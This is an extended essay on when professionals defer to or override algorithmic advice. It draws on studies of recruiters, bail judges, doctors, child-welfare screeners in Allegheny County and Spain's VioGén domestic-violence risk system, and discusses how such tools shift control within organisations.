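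### Saved effort and a ready excuse

Deference can also be a reasonable way to save work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a short model. Let s be the probability that the software is right and e the probability that the expert would be right after working through the case. A correct decision earns the expert R, a wrong one costs P, and working through the case costs c in time and trouble. Accepting the advice is worth sR − (1 − s)P, and working it out is worth eR − (1 − e)P − c. Accepting is at least as good when

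s ≥ e − c/(R + P).

If R and P are both 10 and c is 2, the last term is 0.1. An expert who would be right 90% of the time then does best to accept advice from any software that is right at least 80% of the time. Such an expert may defer to software they correctly believe is less accurate than they are. A heavy caseload, such as the naviHealth coordinators had, increases c.

Holstein and colleagues tested a remedy on 180 people who had to identify distorted images with an AI's help. The usual payment rewarded any correct answer. When the researchers reserved part of the payment for correct answers that people worked out themselves, and offered that part only where the AI was unsure, over-reliance fell and results improved. When they offered a bonus for independent work on every image, people pursued the bonus instead. The participants needed no expertise and could gain at most £1.80, so the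 experiment is better evidence for the model's logic than for how a nurse or recruiter would behave.

Lack of effort is probably not the whole explanation. If it were, paying people to be right should largely solve the problem. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for correct answers made them somewhat more willing to admit that they didn't know and, in one experiment, less inclined to ask for AI advice. But AI advice sharply reduced their willingness to withhold judgement whether or not money was at stake.

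People may also defer because the software gives them an excuse. If a patient comes to harm, "the tool said so" is a more comfortable answer than "I disagreed with it". Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues (2025), in *It's not my responsibility*, varied how much freedom a decision-making algorithm left to workers in two work simulations. In the first, with 276 participants, people behaved unethically more often when the algorithm restricted their freedom, and the researchers attribute this to people shifting responsibility away from themselves. Self-protection is hard to classify as either bias or pressure, because no rule requires the deference but the worker is still guessing how an employer or a court would react.

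These motives probably mix. The registry entry for the Pakistani trial lists three possible causes of uncritical acceptance: diffusion of responsibility, overconfidence in technology and the habit of handing mental work to a machine. A lower diagnostic score is consistent with all three.

### Experts who override too much

People also reject good advice. Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the tendency to discount an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still does better than the human alternative. An expert with this habit will often override the algorithm without making better decisions.

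An early field experiment on hiring shows that the two habits can occur together. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicant's mathematical ability, which he could check against test scores. Some recruiters had no software. The others had a program that they knew was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Recruiters with the 85% program followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75% program. Dell'Acqua concluded that good software can make people less attentive.

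The accuracy figures suggest that recruiters did not simply defer to the software. The behavioural scientist Jason Collins calculates in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) that they were right 72% of the time without software, 75% with the weaker program and 74% with the better one. They would have scored about 85% if they had accepted every recommendation from the better program. They looked at the applications less closely when using it, but still overrode it often enough to lose about 11 percentage points. Recruiters with long experience did worse than novices when the program was always right, because they overrode it more. Collins also points out that the instructions described the better program more favourably, so its accuracy may not explain the difference in behaviour.

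Experts' decisions sometimes barely change with the software's output. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy that scored each applicant from 1 to 10, and chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, with an average gap of two points. Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

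This is good evidence against mechanical deference, since officers who simply followed the score would have produced a clear difference. A milder influence is still possible. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of one percentage point, which the data cannot quite exclude, would mean a quarter more admissions. The university also presented the score as a rough guide for allocating attention and never used it as a cut-off. Lee and colleagues warn that results might differ where an institution rewards mechanical compliance, which their experiment did not test.

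*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports similar evidence from a trial in working clinics. Researchers tested whether a computer could distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from those of physicians whose patients had not. It did little better than chance, so the physicians were probably not copying the model's assessments wholesale. But the result would be much the same if the chatbot had mostly suggested what they were going to write anyway, and the test does not show what physicians do with a wrong suggestion.

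### How to separate pressure from bias

A nurse who believes a false alert and a nurse who fears the penalty for ignoring it will both act on it. To tell these motives apart, researchers would have to give the same professionals comparable cases and the same software, include some deliberately wrong recommendations, and change only what happens after an override. In one round, nobody would record overrides. In other rounds, the organisation would log them by name, penalise the wrong ones or require a supervisor's signature. The order of the rounds would have to be random, because people learn as they go. The researchers would also need plenty of correct recommendations to count the bad overrides each rule prevents.

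They would also need each person's private opinion, as in the Russian experiment. Suppose the software is wrong in 100 cases, and experts working alone would get 80 right. After seeing the advice, they give the correct answer on a confidential form in 60 cases, but enter the correct decision in only 35 when threatened with a sanction. The drop from 80 to 60 comes from experts changing their minds, which nobody ordered them to do, and the drop from 60 to 35 comes from experts complying with advice they still believe is wrong.

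The split is imperfect because pressure can also change beliefs. A nurse who expects to have to comply may stop examining the patient closely, and will then sincerely have no reason to disagree. Comparing the confidential answers from rounds with and without sanctions would reveal this effect. Asking for an opinion before showing the AI's suggestion could itself reduce the deference under study. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which even physicians deferred more when they saw the suggestion before forming their own view.

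No published study appears to have made this comparison with professionals. Holstein and colleagues changed the incentives, but their participants were lay people and the change favoured independent work. They describe the role of incentives in such decisions as largely unexplored. Jolly and colleagues restricted workers' freedom but measured unethical behaviour, not the acceptance of wrong advice. Lee and colleagues cite research on the Allegheny County child-protection hotline in which staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This shows that requiring approval does not stop every justified override, but we cannot tell how many it does stop without a comparable period in which staff could override alone.

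An employer's records might come close to separating automation bias from the effect of a management target. When naviHealth tightened its length-of-stay target for 2023, many of the same coordinators presumably kept using the same software. If their patients' stays then moved closer to the software's estimates while the patient mix and the software stayed the same, automation bias would be a poor explanation, because nothing would have made the estimates more believable.

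Knowing why its experts defer to the software would help an organisation decide what to fix. Training is meant for people who trust the software too much, and it may help them, although planted errors still misled the physicians in Pakistan after they had taken a course. (All of them had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.) Training offers much less to a nurse who recognises a false alert but follows it because she fears discipline. It might make her more confident, which helps if she was already close to overriding the alert, but she could still be disciplined. Removing that threat would not have helped the dermatologists who gave up correct answers, because they faced no penalty.

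## When the expert's judgement should prevail

Removing the pressure to comply helps patients only if experts are right often enough when they override the software. Researchers have studied this among recruiters, judges, doctors and child-protection staff, and many of their findings favour the software.

### The case for making experts comply

Suppose software and an expert answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the software gets 90 right and the expert 80. They score the same on the questions where they agree, so the software must be right on ten more of the questions where they disagree than the expert is. If the expert overruled the software every time they disagreed, the number of correct answers would fall from 90 to 80.

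Experts can do better than this by choosing when to insist, but many choose badly. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that had begun to use an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Firms encouraged their hiring managers to consider the rating but left the choice to them. The median worker stayed only 99 days, after weeks of paid training, so the firms were keen to hire people who would stay longer. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while another with a better rating went unhired.

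On average, managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made, and some made far more than others. The more exceptions they made, the sooner their hires left. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) than at one whose managers often did (the 90th). On a 99-day stay, that is about two weeks.

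In the firms that recorded output per hour, frequent exceptions brought no measurable gain in productivity that might have justified shorter stays. The researchers also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for reds stayed roughly 14% longer than those reds, and yellows passed over for reds stayed roughly 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4% longer, and that difference was statistically uncertain.

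The firms' records list hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks the same as one who ignored them. The pattern held where there were at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes refusals a less likely explanation. The study also compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so it does not show that a complete ban on exceptions would have worked even better.

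### Bail judges and their overrides

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 decisions by 62 bail judges in a large American city. Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. Under the law there, they could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored each risk from 1 to 6 and recommended detaining anyone with the highest score for a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

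A judge who detains nearly everyone will see little misconduct, so raw misconduct rates don't show who predicts it best. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the city had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved from similar defendants who had come before more lenient judges. This is reasonable because the court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random.

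The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override.

These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which tended to last less than five minutes. The report contained a few things the algorithm did not use, such as a description of the charges and whether the defendant was homeless. But the judges had not examined the defendants as a nurse examines a patient. The study is strong evidence about experts who read much the same file as the software, but weaker evidence about experts who see the case for themselves.

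Even doctors, who see their patients, can be poor judges of when to make an exception. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Abaluck and colleagues on guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment could not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors did no better than chance.

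### The judges who beat the algorithm

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, with less misconduct among the defendants they released at the same release rate. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to be how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, these judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors, including race.

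The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, after these judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such reaction.

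The better judges had served for about as long as the others, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Years of service, such as Adam Hart's 14 as a nurse, are therefore a poor substitute for a record of how someone's overrides turned out. Banning overrides would have improved most judges' decisions but made the best judges' decisions worse.

Pressure to comply does not necessarily remove the bad overrides either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same three researchers, found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal afterwards. More defendants spent time in jail, but misconduct hardly changed, so there was little benefit to public safety.

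### What the software can miss

An expert may know something that never reached the software, as the better judges apparently did. The case may also be unusual. Imagine a program that is right about 900 of 1,000 patients but wrong about all 20 who are on dialysis. A nurse who was right about only 12 of those 20 would assess dialysis patients better than the program, even if she was much worse at everything else.

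Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Finkelstein and colleagues in which physicians and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew when the guidelines did not fit. This explanation is a guess, and doctors may also be overconfident about their own families.

The software may also be faulty. Even a program with a good track record can fail when a database connection breaks, and the people using it may be the only ones in a position to notice. A child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania unintentionally tested whether users do notice.

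### The Allegheny child-welfare tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports suspected neglect, a call screener gathers information and runs the tool. It uses hundreds of items from county records to give the family a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a court will remove a child from the home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

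*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that the software originally labelled a case a "mandatory screen-in" if a child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal, and that staff then needed a supervisor's approval to leave the case uninvestigated. Despite the label, staff investigated only 61% of these cases between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019).

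The county has since changed the rule. As Allegheny County DHS (2024) explains, staff see the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number if the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16. They see "low-risk protocol" if the score is 12 or less and all the children are at least seven. The software preselects the matching decision, which supervisors can change and regularly do. The default now pushes staff towards investigating some families and away from investigating others.

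### The period of wrong scores

For some time after the launch, database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so the tool showed some staff the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did. Most errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

Staff did pay attention to the tool. Before its launch they investigated 58% of the cases that would have received the label, and afterwards 71%. Yet their decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, they were about equally likely to investigate whether the displayed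 score was very low or high.

Later outcomes suggest that staff were right about many of these families. Among investigated cases in the 11-to-15 band, the agency later offered services in more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others. According to the county, investigators never see the score, so it could not have swayed them directly.

Staff were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The need for a supervisor's approval may explain part of this, but not all of it, because staff also corrected few of the inflated scores below the cut-off, where they needed no approval. They may have preferred an unnecessary visit to a missed case of abuse.

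De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff caught so many errors because they could see the correct history in the underlying records and had learned the job before the tool existed. Nobody has shown that screeners who start now, and have never worked without a score, would do as well.

### Racial disparities

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) estimates what would have happened if the tool had decided alone between 2016 and 2018. It would have sent 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children for investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% of the Black children and 43.1% of the white children, a gap of 7.1 points. Staff also investigated fewer children overall, which tends to shrink any gap. But the ratio of the Black rate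 to the white rate also fell, from 1.36 to 1.16, so the drop in investigations does not fully explain the smaller gap.

In interviews, child welfare workers said they looked at the whole situation and gave less weight to some of the factors the tool counted. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the GroupLens researchers' summary of their own study, quotes one worker as saying that a person's time in prison ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Counting old criminal records puts groups that the police have arrested more often at a greater disadvantage, so a worker who ignores those records may reduce racial disparities without meaning to.

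The county argues that the tool itself reduced disparities, citing research by Rittenhouse and colleagues in which the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk cases fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the launch. Both claims can be true, because Stapleton and colleagues compare staff who have the tool with the tool alone, while the county compares them with staff who had no tool. It is less clear how much the tool helped, since in the data that Stapleton and colleagues used, the gap across all discretionary cases fell from 7.8 to 7.1 points after the launch.

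A smaller gap also does not prove that the decisions were better. Stapleton and colleagues first calculated that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for staff. Within weeks, the county sent them corrected data that changed the figures to 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. They now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. They add that the comparison measures workers against the outcomes the tool predicts, not the ones the workers are trying to achieve.

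### The pressure workers described

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours watching and interviewing nine of the county's call screeners and four supervisors. They list organisational pressure as one of the four main influences on how much workers relied on the score. The county's own review of the research acknowledges that some screeners felt pressure to follow the recommendations or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required, and that they thought managers discounted their feedback. Workers also did not know which data the tool used, and some reran it with slightly different information to find out how it worked.

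Thirteen people are too few to show how common these feelings were among many staff over several years. But their accounts fit the records, which show that staff often overrode the tool and still left many false labels in place. On its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County DHS describes the score as supporting professional judgement, not replacing it. Workers who have to justify their decisions only when they disagree with the score may understandably not see it that way.

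The workers' reason for overriding the tool, that it lacks context, is common elsewhere. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on old data and didn't account for the circumstances, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score. Because this explanation is true of every case, workers can use it to justify bad overrides as well as good ones.

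### A tool that nobody had to follow

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in Colorado, choosing at random which of 4,681 cases came with a risk score. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. They could choose whether to look at the score, and did so in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with scores, although the teams investigated no more families than before. The teams did not simply pick the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them time searching through a family's history and let them focus more on recent changes. Grimon and Mills also point out that the score predicts how much danger a child is in, while the workers had to judge whether an investigation would help. A high-risk family may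 already be getting all the help the agency can offer.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, and better than they would have done if required to investigate every family above a certain score. These estimates are calculations, not experimental results, because legal and practical obstacles prevented a test of the algorithm deciding alone. The 21% reduction does come from the experiment, and it is among the best evidence that software can help experts who remain free to disagree with it.

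### Doctors with and without AI

The ideal comparison for hospitals would cover doctors alone, the software alone, and doctors using the software. The older evidence on doctors using AI is discouraging. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions improved radiologists' average accuracy only when the radiologists also received information about the patient's background.

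More recent results are better, though mixed. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians got about 87 more of their 736 answers right after seeing the language model's advice. They switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong one 17 times, so they must have corrected about 104 of their own mistakes, or about six for every correct answer they lost.

If these physicians had been required to accept every answer from the model, they would have lost another 31 correct answers, the ones they kept when the model was wrong. They might also have gained more than that, because some physicians presumably kept a wrong answer after the model had given the right one. The rule would have raised accuracy further only if there were more than 31 such cases, and the rise in average accuracy does not show how many there were.

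Figures like these go out of date quickly because the models keep improving. A more accurate model will be right in a larger share of its disagreements with doctors, so the case for overriding it will depend more and more on knowledge that only the doctor has.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons once they recognise an authority more reliable than themselves. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this debate to AI systems. Preemptionists hold that the authority's verdict should replace people's own reasons entirely. On the rival "total evidence" view, the verdict is a weighty reason that people should add to those they already have.

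Preemptionists argue that if an authority is right more often than you are, departing from its verdict for your own reasons will lose you more right answers than it gains, so you will be right most often if you leave those reasons out. Lange traces this argument to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. By the same reasoning, the expert with 80 correct answers should accept the answers of the program with 90.

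Lange objects that even a reliable authority may not have considered everything that a less reliable person knows. Software's output carries no sign of uncertainty and often comes without reasons, so people who have seen it succeed may assume that it already accounts for their evidence. A doctor who drops their own reasoning for an unexplained output also ends up with a diagnosis they do not understand.

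Lange recommends that people defer to reliable software unless the question falls outside the area where the software has been validated, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence the software plausibly did not take into account.

If a program is right 90% of the time, an expert is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, then in 100 yes-or-no questions only the program would be right on 18 (0.9 × 0.2 × 100) and only the expert on 8 (0.1 × 0.8 × 100). When they disagree, the odds are therefore 18 to 8 in favour of the program, and the expert should defer to it unless they have further evidence strong enough to outweigh those odds.

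Now suppose the expert finds a further fact that the program had no record of, and that such a fact is k times as likely to turn up when the program is wrong as when it is right. The odds that the expert is right become 8k to 18. They favour the expert when

k > 18/8 = 2.25.

If the program's accuracy rises to 95%, the odds start at 19 to 4 and k has to be more than 4.75. (Both figures assume that the two possible mistakes are equally harmful.)

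On this calculation, the preemptionists are right when the expert has no new evidence, and their opponents are right when the expert has strong new evidence. The evidence has to be informative as well as new, and in practice people misjudge k. The weaker bail judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which the algorithm did not use. Lange's fourth exception would have let them set the recommendation aside, even though an address told them little about whether a defendant would misbehave.

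Hart's catheter passes this test more easily, because it had a direct bearing on whether a rapid infusion was safe.

### A thousand sepsis alerts

Even a reliable count of who is right more often leaves out how much harm each mistake does. Imagine a hospital with 1,000 sepsis alerts, of which 120 are real. Its nurses override 500 of them, and 20 of those 500 turn out to be real. Their overrides spare 480 patients a needless treatment and delay a needed treatment for 20. If a delay does h times as much harm as a needless treatment, the overrides are worthwhile only when

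480 > 20h, or h < 24.

The table compares these nurses with three cruder policies. A decision counts as correct if a patient with sepsis is treated promptly or a patient without sepsis is not treated for it.

| Policy | Needless treatments | Delayed treatments | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every alert | 880 | 0 | 12% |
| Let the nurses override 500 | 400 | 20 | 58% |
| Override 500 at random | 440 | 60 | 50% |
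| Ignore every alert | 0 | 120 | 88% |

Ignoring every alert produces the most correct decisions, but it delays treatment for every patient with sepsis. If a delay is ten times as harmful as a needless treatment, ignoring every alert is the worst of the four policies and letting the nurses decide is the best. If a delay is 30 times as harmful, following every alert is best, although it produces the fewest correct decisions. Letting the nurses decide is better than either following or ignoring every alert when a delay is between 4 and 24 times as harmful as a needless treatment.

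The nurses were right in 96% of their overrides. But 88% of the alerts were false, so overriding alerts at random would have been right 88% of the time, and only the 8-point difference reflects the nurses' skill. Random overrides would be worthwhile only if a delay was less than about 7.3 times as harmful as a needless treatment (440/60), while the limit for the nurses' overrides was 24 times.

The hospital could do better still by looking at how sure the nurses were. Suppose that in 400 of the 500 overrides they had examined the patient and found a clear reason for doubt, and 8 of those patients had sepsis. In the other 100 they had only a vague suspicion, and 12 patients had sepsis. The 400 confident overrides spared 392 patients unnecessary treatment and delayed treatment for 8, so they are worthwhile as long as a delay is no more than 49 times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment. The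 100 doubtful ones spared 88 and delayed treatment for 12, which is no better than chance.

If a delay is 30 times as harmful as a needless treatment, the 500 overrides together do more harm than good. But the 400 that nurses were confident about still help patients, so the hospital should let those stand and ask nurses to follow the alert in the other 100 cases. The hospital could not have worked this out from the average accuracy of the nurses or the software.

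## Whether control moves away from the front line

A hospital's rule about which overrides to allow applies to every future patient who triggers an alert, while a nurse's own decision affects only the patient in front of her. Critics of AI recommendations argue that such rules move control from the people who see the cases to people who never see them.

Control, in this argument, is the ability to determine outcomes across many cases. A rough measure is the number of outcomes that would change if one person or office chose differently. Suppose 100 police officers each rate the danger in 200 cases a year with the help of a program, and headquarters lowers the cut-off for police protection so that 2,000 more cases qualify. If every officer follows the program, headquarters has changed 2,000 outcomes. If officers would have decided a share r of those cases the same way whatever the program showed,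 headquarters has changed

2,000 × (1 − r).

With r at one half, that is 1,000 outcomes, while an officer can change 200 at most.

How often officers agree with the program does not show how much it influences their decisions. An officer who agrees in 95% of cases may be following its recommendations, or may have reached the same decisions independently. In the university admissions experiment, showing officers a different score hardly changed their decisions, so whoever chose the scoring model had little control over those decisions.

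### The argument and its premises

The claim that control concentrates rests on three premises:

1. Whoever chooses the software, its cut-off and the protocol settles many cases at once.
2. Front-line experts who have to follow the result have less discretion than before.
3. The discretion they lose does not reappear elsewhere, either in other parts of their own work or among other people who decide individual cases.

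Niu (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Chancellor Trap*, drawing on the history of imperial China. Emperors kept the right to decide but could not read every report, so the officials who sorted and drafted documents gained power. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who began as messengers came to choose which reports the emperor saw first. Niu argues that AI systems that retrieve, rank and draft documents are now in the same position, while the person who signs keeps only formal authority.

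Niu also compares countries between 2016 and 2024 and finds fewer publicly recorded AI failures where the state was more capable and more digitised. Such governments may be handling their failures out of public view, as Niu suggests, but they may also have had fewer failures. The history explains how control could shift without a change in the law, but evidence that it has shifted has to come from particular organisations. Police forces have some of the longest experience.

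### Los Angeles and Pasco County

For most of the 2010s the Los Angeles Police Department used PredPol, a commercial program that predicted where property crime was most likely on each shift, based on the type, place and time of past crimes. It marked these places on a map as boxes 500 feet (about 150 metres) across. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did long fieldwork in the department, describes how supervisors set targets for the time patrol officers spent in the boxes.

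In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), Brayne and Angèle Christin report that officers resented the monitoring and feared that the software would devalue their skills. Many resisted by stalling or by blocking or obscuring the data that supervisors wanted. The police union had opposed switching on the locators in patrol cars, which would have shown whether officers were where they were supposed to be.

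The targets reduced officers' choice of where to patrol, but officers still chose whom to stop once they were there. Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation rather than remove it. That counts against the third premise, though the public may find hidden discretion harder to challenge. The department dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing the pandemic's effect on its budget.

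From 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, decided whom its deputies should visit by scoring residents on their criminal histories, including arrests that had led to no conviction. Analysts used the scores to draw up a list of likely offenders, and deputies repeatedly visited the homes of the people on it, often without a new crime to investigate. The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that the programme had reached nearly 1,000 people in five years, some of them children, and that deputies had cited families for overgrown grass and missing house numbers.

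Deputies could not take a family off the list, so control over whom to visit moved to the analysts and the sheriff. But deputies had more power over the family at the door than before, because the list gave them a reason to return and they could choose what to look for. The sheriff's office later ended the programme, and in a 2024 settlement it admitted violating residents' constitutional rights.

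### How Spain rates the danger to women

The largest current example is VioGén, which Spanish police have used since July 2007 to estimate whether a woman will suffer further violence from a partner or former partner. In *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*, Baena (2026) reports 111,166 cases under follow-up. Catalonia and the Basque Country use their own tools.

An officer takes the woman's statement, checks it against other sources where possible and fills in a form on matters such as threats, weapons and jealousy. A formula turns the answers into a risk level, which determines what protection the police give her, from advice and telephone numbers to a permanent guard, and how soon they must assess her again.

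reframe[Tech], a project of Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the computed level in 95% of cases. That figure is old, and like any agreement rate it does not show how many officers were deferring. It may even include some who thought the level too high, because officers may raise the level but not lower it.

Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes a news report on Lobna Hemid, who was killed after officers accepted a low risk rating. She went to the police in Madrid in 2022. An officer answered the form's 35 questions, the result was "low", and Hemid went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes the death of a woman who had a higher rating.

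The officer in Madrid had the power to raise Hemid's risk level. The outcome doesn't show whether the officer had good reason to do so that night, because very few women at any level are later killed. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a study by researchers in Valencia with data mostly up to 2022, warns against judging VioGén by these deaths alone.

### What the 2025 version changed

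VioGén-2 came into service in October 2024, and a new protocol for using it took effect on 1 July 2025 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025). *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), which contains the rules, describes the officer as making the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system. But the detailed rules still allow officers only to raise the risk level, and only because of signs of danger that the form does not cover.

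The level can come down if officers fill in the form again and the formula gives a lower result. Otherwise, officers cannot override it downwards, however certain they are that it is too high.

Officers may override the system by raising a case's risk level, but this commits their colleagues to extra work. After a case's first follow-up, police must reassess it within 30 days if the level is medium, within seven days if it is high and within 72 hours if it is extreme. They must also carry out the protective measures set for each level. In July 2022 the system had 2,839 protection officers for about 73,000 women, or roughly 26 women each. The extra work can discourage officers from raising levels even if nobody threatens them with discipline.

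The new protocol also abolished the lowest of the five levels, "risk not appreciated", and placed those cases in the "low" category. The ministry explained that the old name was misleading because some women at that level had later suffered serious assaults. The ministry's decision changed the label on every such case in the system, and no officer could have made a comparable change.

*El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the interior ministry has analysed dozens of murders and attempted murders and is preparing another change, a protocol with new risk factors that the next government will have to introduce. The Madrid regional government also wants changes but had to ask for them, because the formula belongs to the ministry. According to *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026), it requested an urgent review of the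 algorithms after finding that only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme rating.

VioGén is strong evidence that whoever sets the risk levels and the protocol decides many cases at once. Martínez Garay calls these design choices ultimately political, because they determine which aims come first and which drawbacks are acceptable. The ministry chose to accept many false alarms in order to miss as few endangered women as possible. In an early study of 407 cases, 17 of the 196 women rated low or above reported new violence within three months, as did 3 of the 211 women with the lowest rating.

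### Where discretion survives

The rules on levels and measures reduce officers' discretion, but officers still have some in how they answer the form. Two police officers and the head of a forensic unit in Valencia told Martínez Garay's team that almost every item requires a judgement. For example, an officer has to decide whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated or whether a woman who gave in out of fear was forced into sex. Two officers could hear the same story, answer differently and get different levels from the same formula.

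This discretion is hard to see in the records. Raising a level is recorded as an override, but when an officer doubts a woman's account and answers "no" or "don't know", the record shows only an ordinary form and a computed level that the officer accepted. The 2025 rules let officers complete the form as often as necessary for up to 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the police report. The rule is meant to improve the information gathered, but it would also let an officer try different answers until the level looked right. No published evidence shows whether this happens, or how often.

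Officers also have some say over when to close a case. If a woman's risk is low and no court measures are in force, the evaluating officer can end active follow-up if they judge that the conditions for another assault are absent. The officer must have contacted her at least once and reassessed the risk after the first court hearing. For some complex cases, the 2025 protocol adds a period of supervision before closure.

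Judges still decide on the most powerful measures, such as restraining orders and pretrial detention. They receive the VioGén report along with other evidence, and Martínez Garay found that they gave the rating little weight. The same rating is close to binding for the police, so the software alone cannot explain its influence on them.

The number of men who could be jailed needlessly is a good reason not to make the rating binding on judges as well. In a summary of the Valencia research, Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues consider the alert that VioGén issues when it detects a risk of lethal violence. In 2024 about 11,000 cases carried this alert at any one time. The alert would identify at best 13 of the roughly 16 women killed each year after an earlier complaint. Jailing the men in all 11,000 cases would therefore mean about 846 detentions for each killing it might prevent. Extra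 police protection for all 11,000 women is much easier to justify, because it hardly restricts the men's rights.

### Judges who went back to their habits

Kentucky tried to give risk scores more influence over its judges' decisions. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail and made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason, even a short one.

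In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar and economist Megan Stevenson found that judges changed their practice sharply when the law took effect, but that much of the change wore off over the following years as they returned to their old habits. The legislature had chosen one rule for the whole state, but judges could disregard it with little consequence for themselves, so the legislature's control over outcomes shrank and r in the formula above rose.

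Unlike a nurse or a naviHealth coordinator, Kentucky's judges had rank, independence and an easy way to override the recommendation. The case therefore limits the concentration argument to organisations that make overriding difficult, rather than refuting it. The return of discretion was also not clearly good for defendants. The economist Alex Albright found that, among people with similar moderate scores, Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants than for white defendants.

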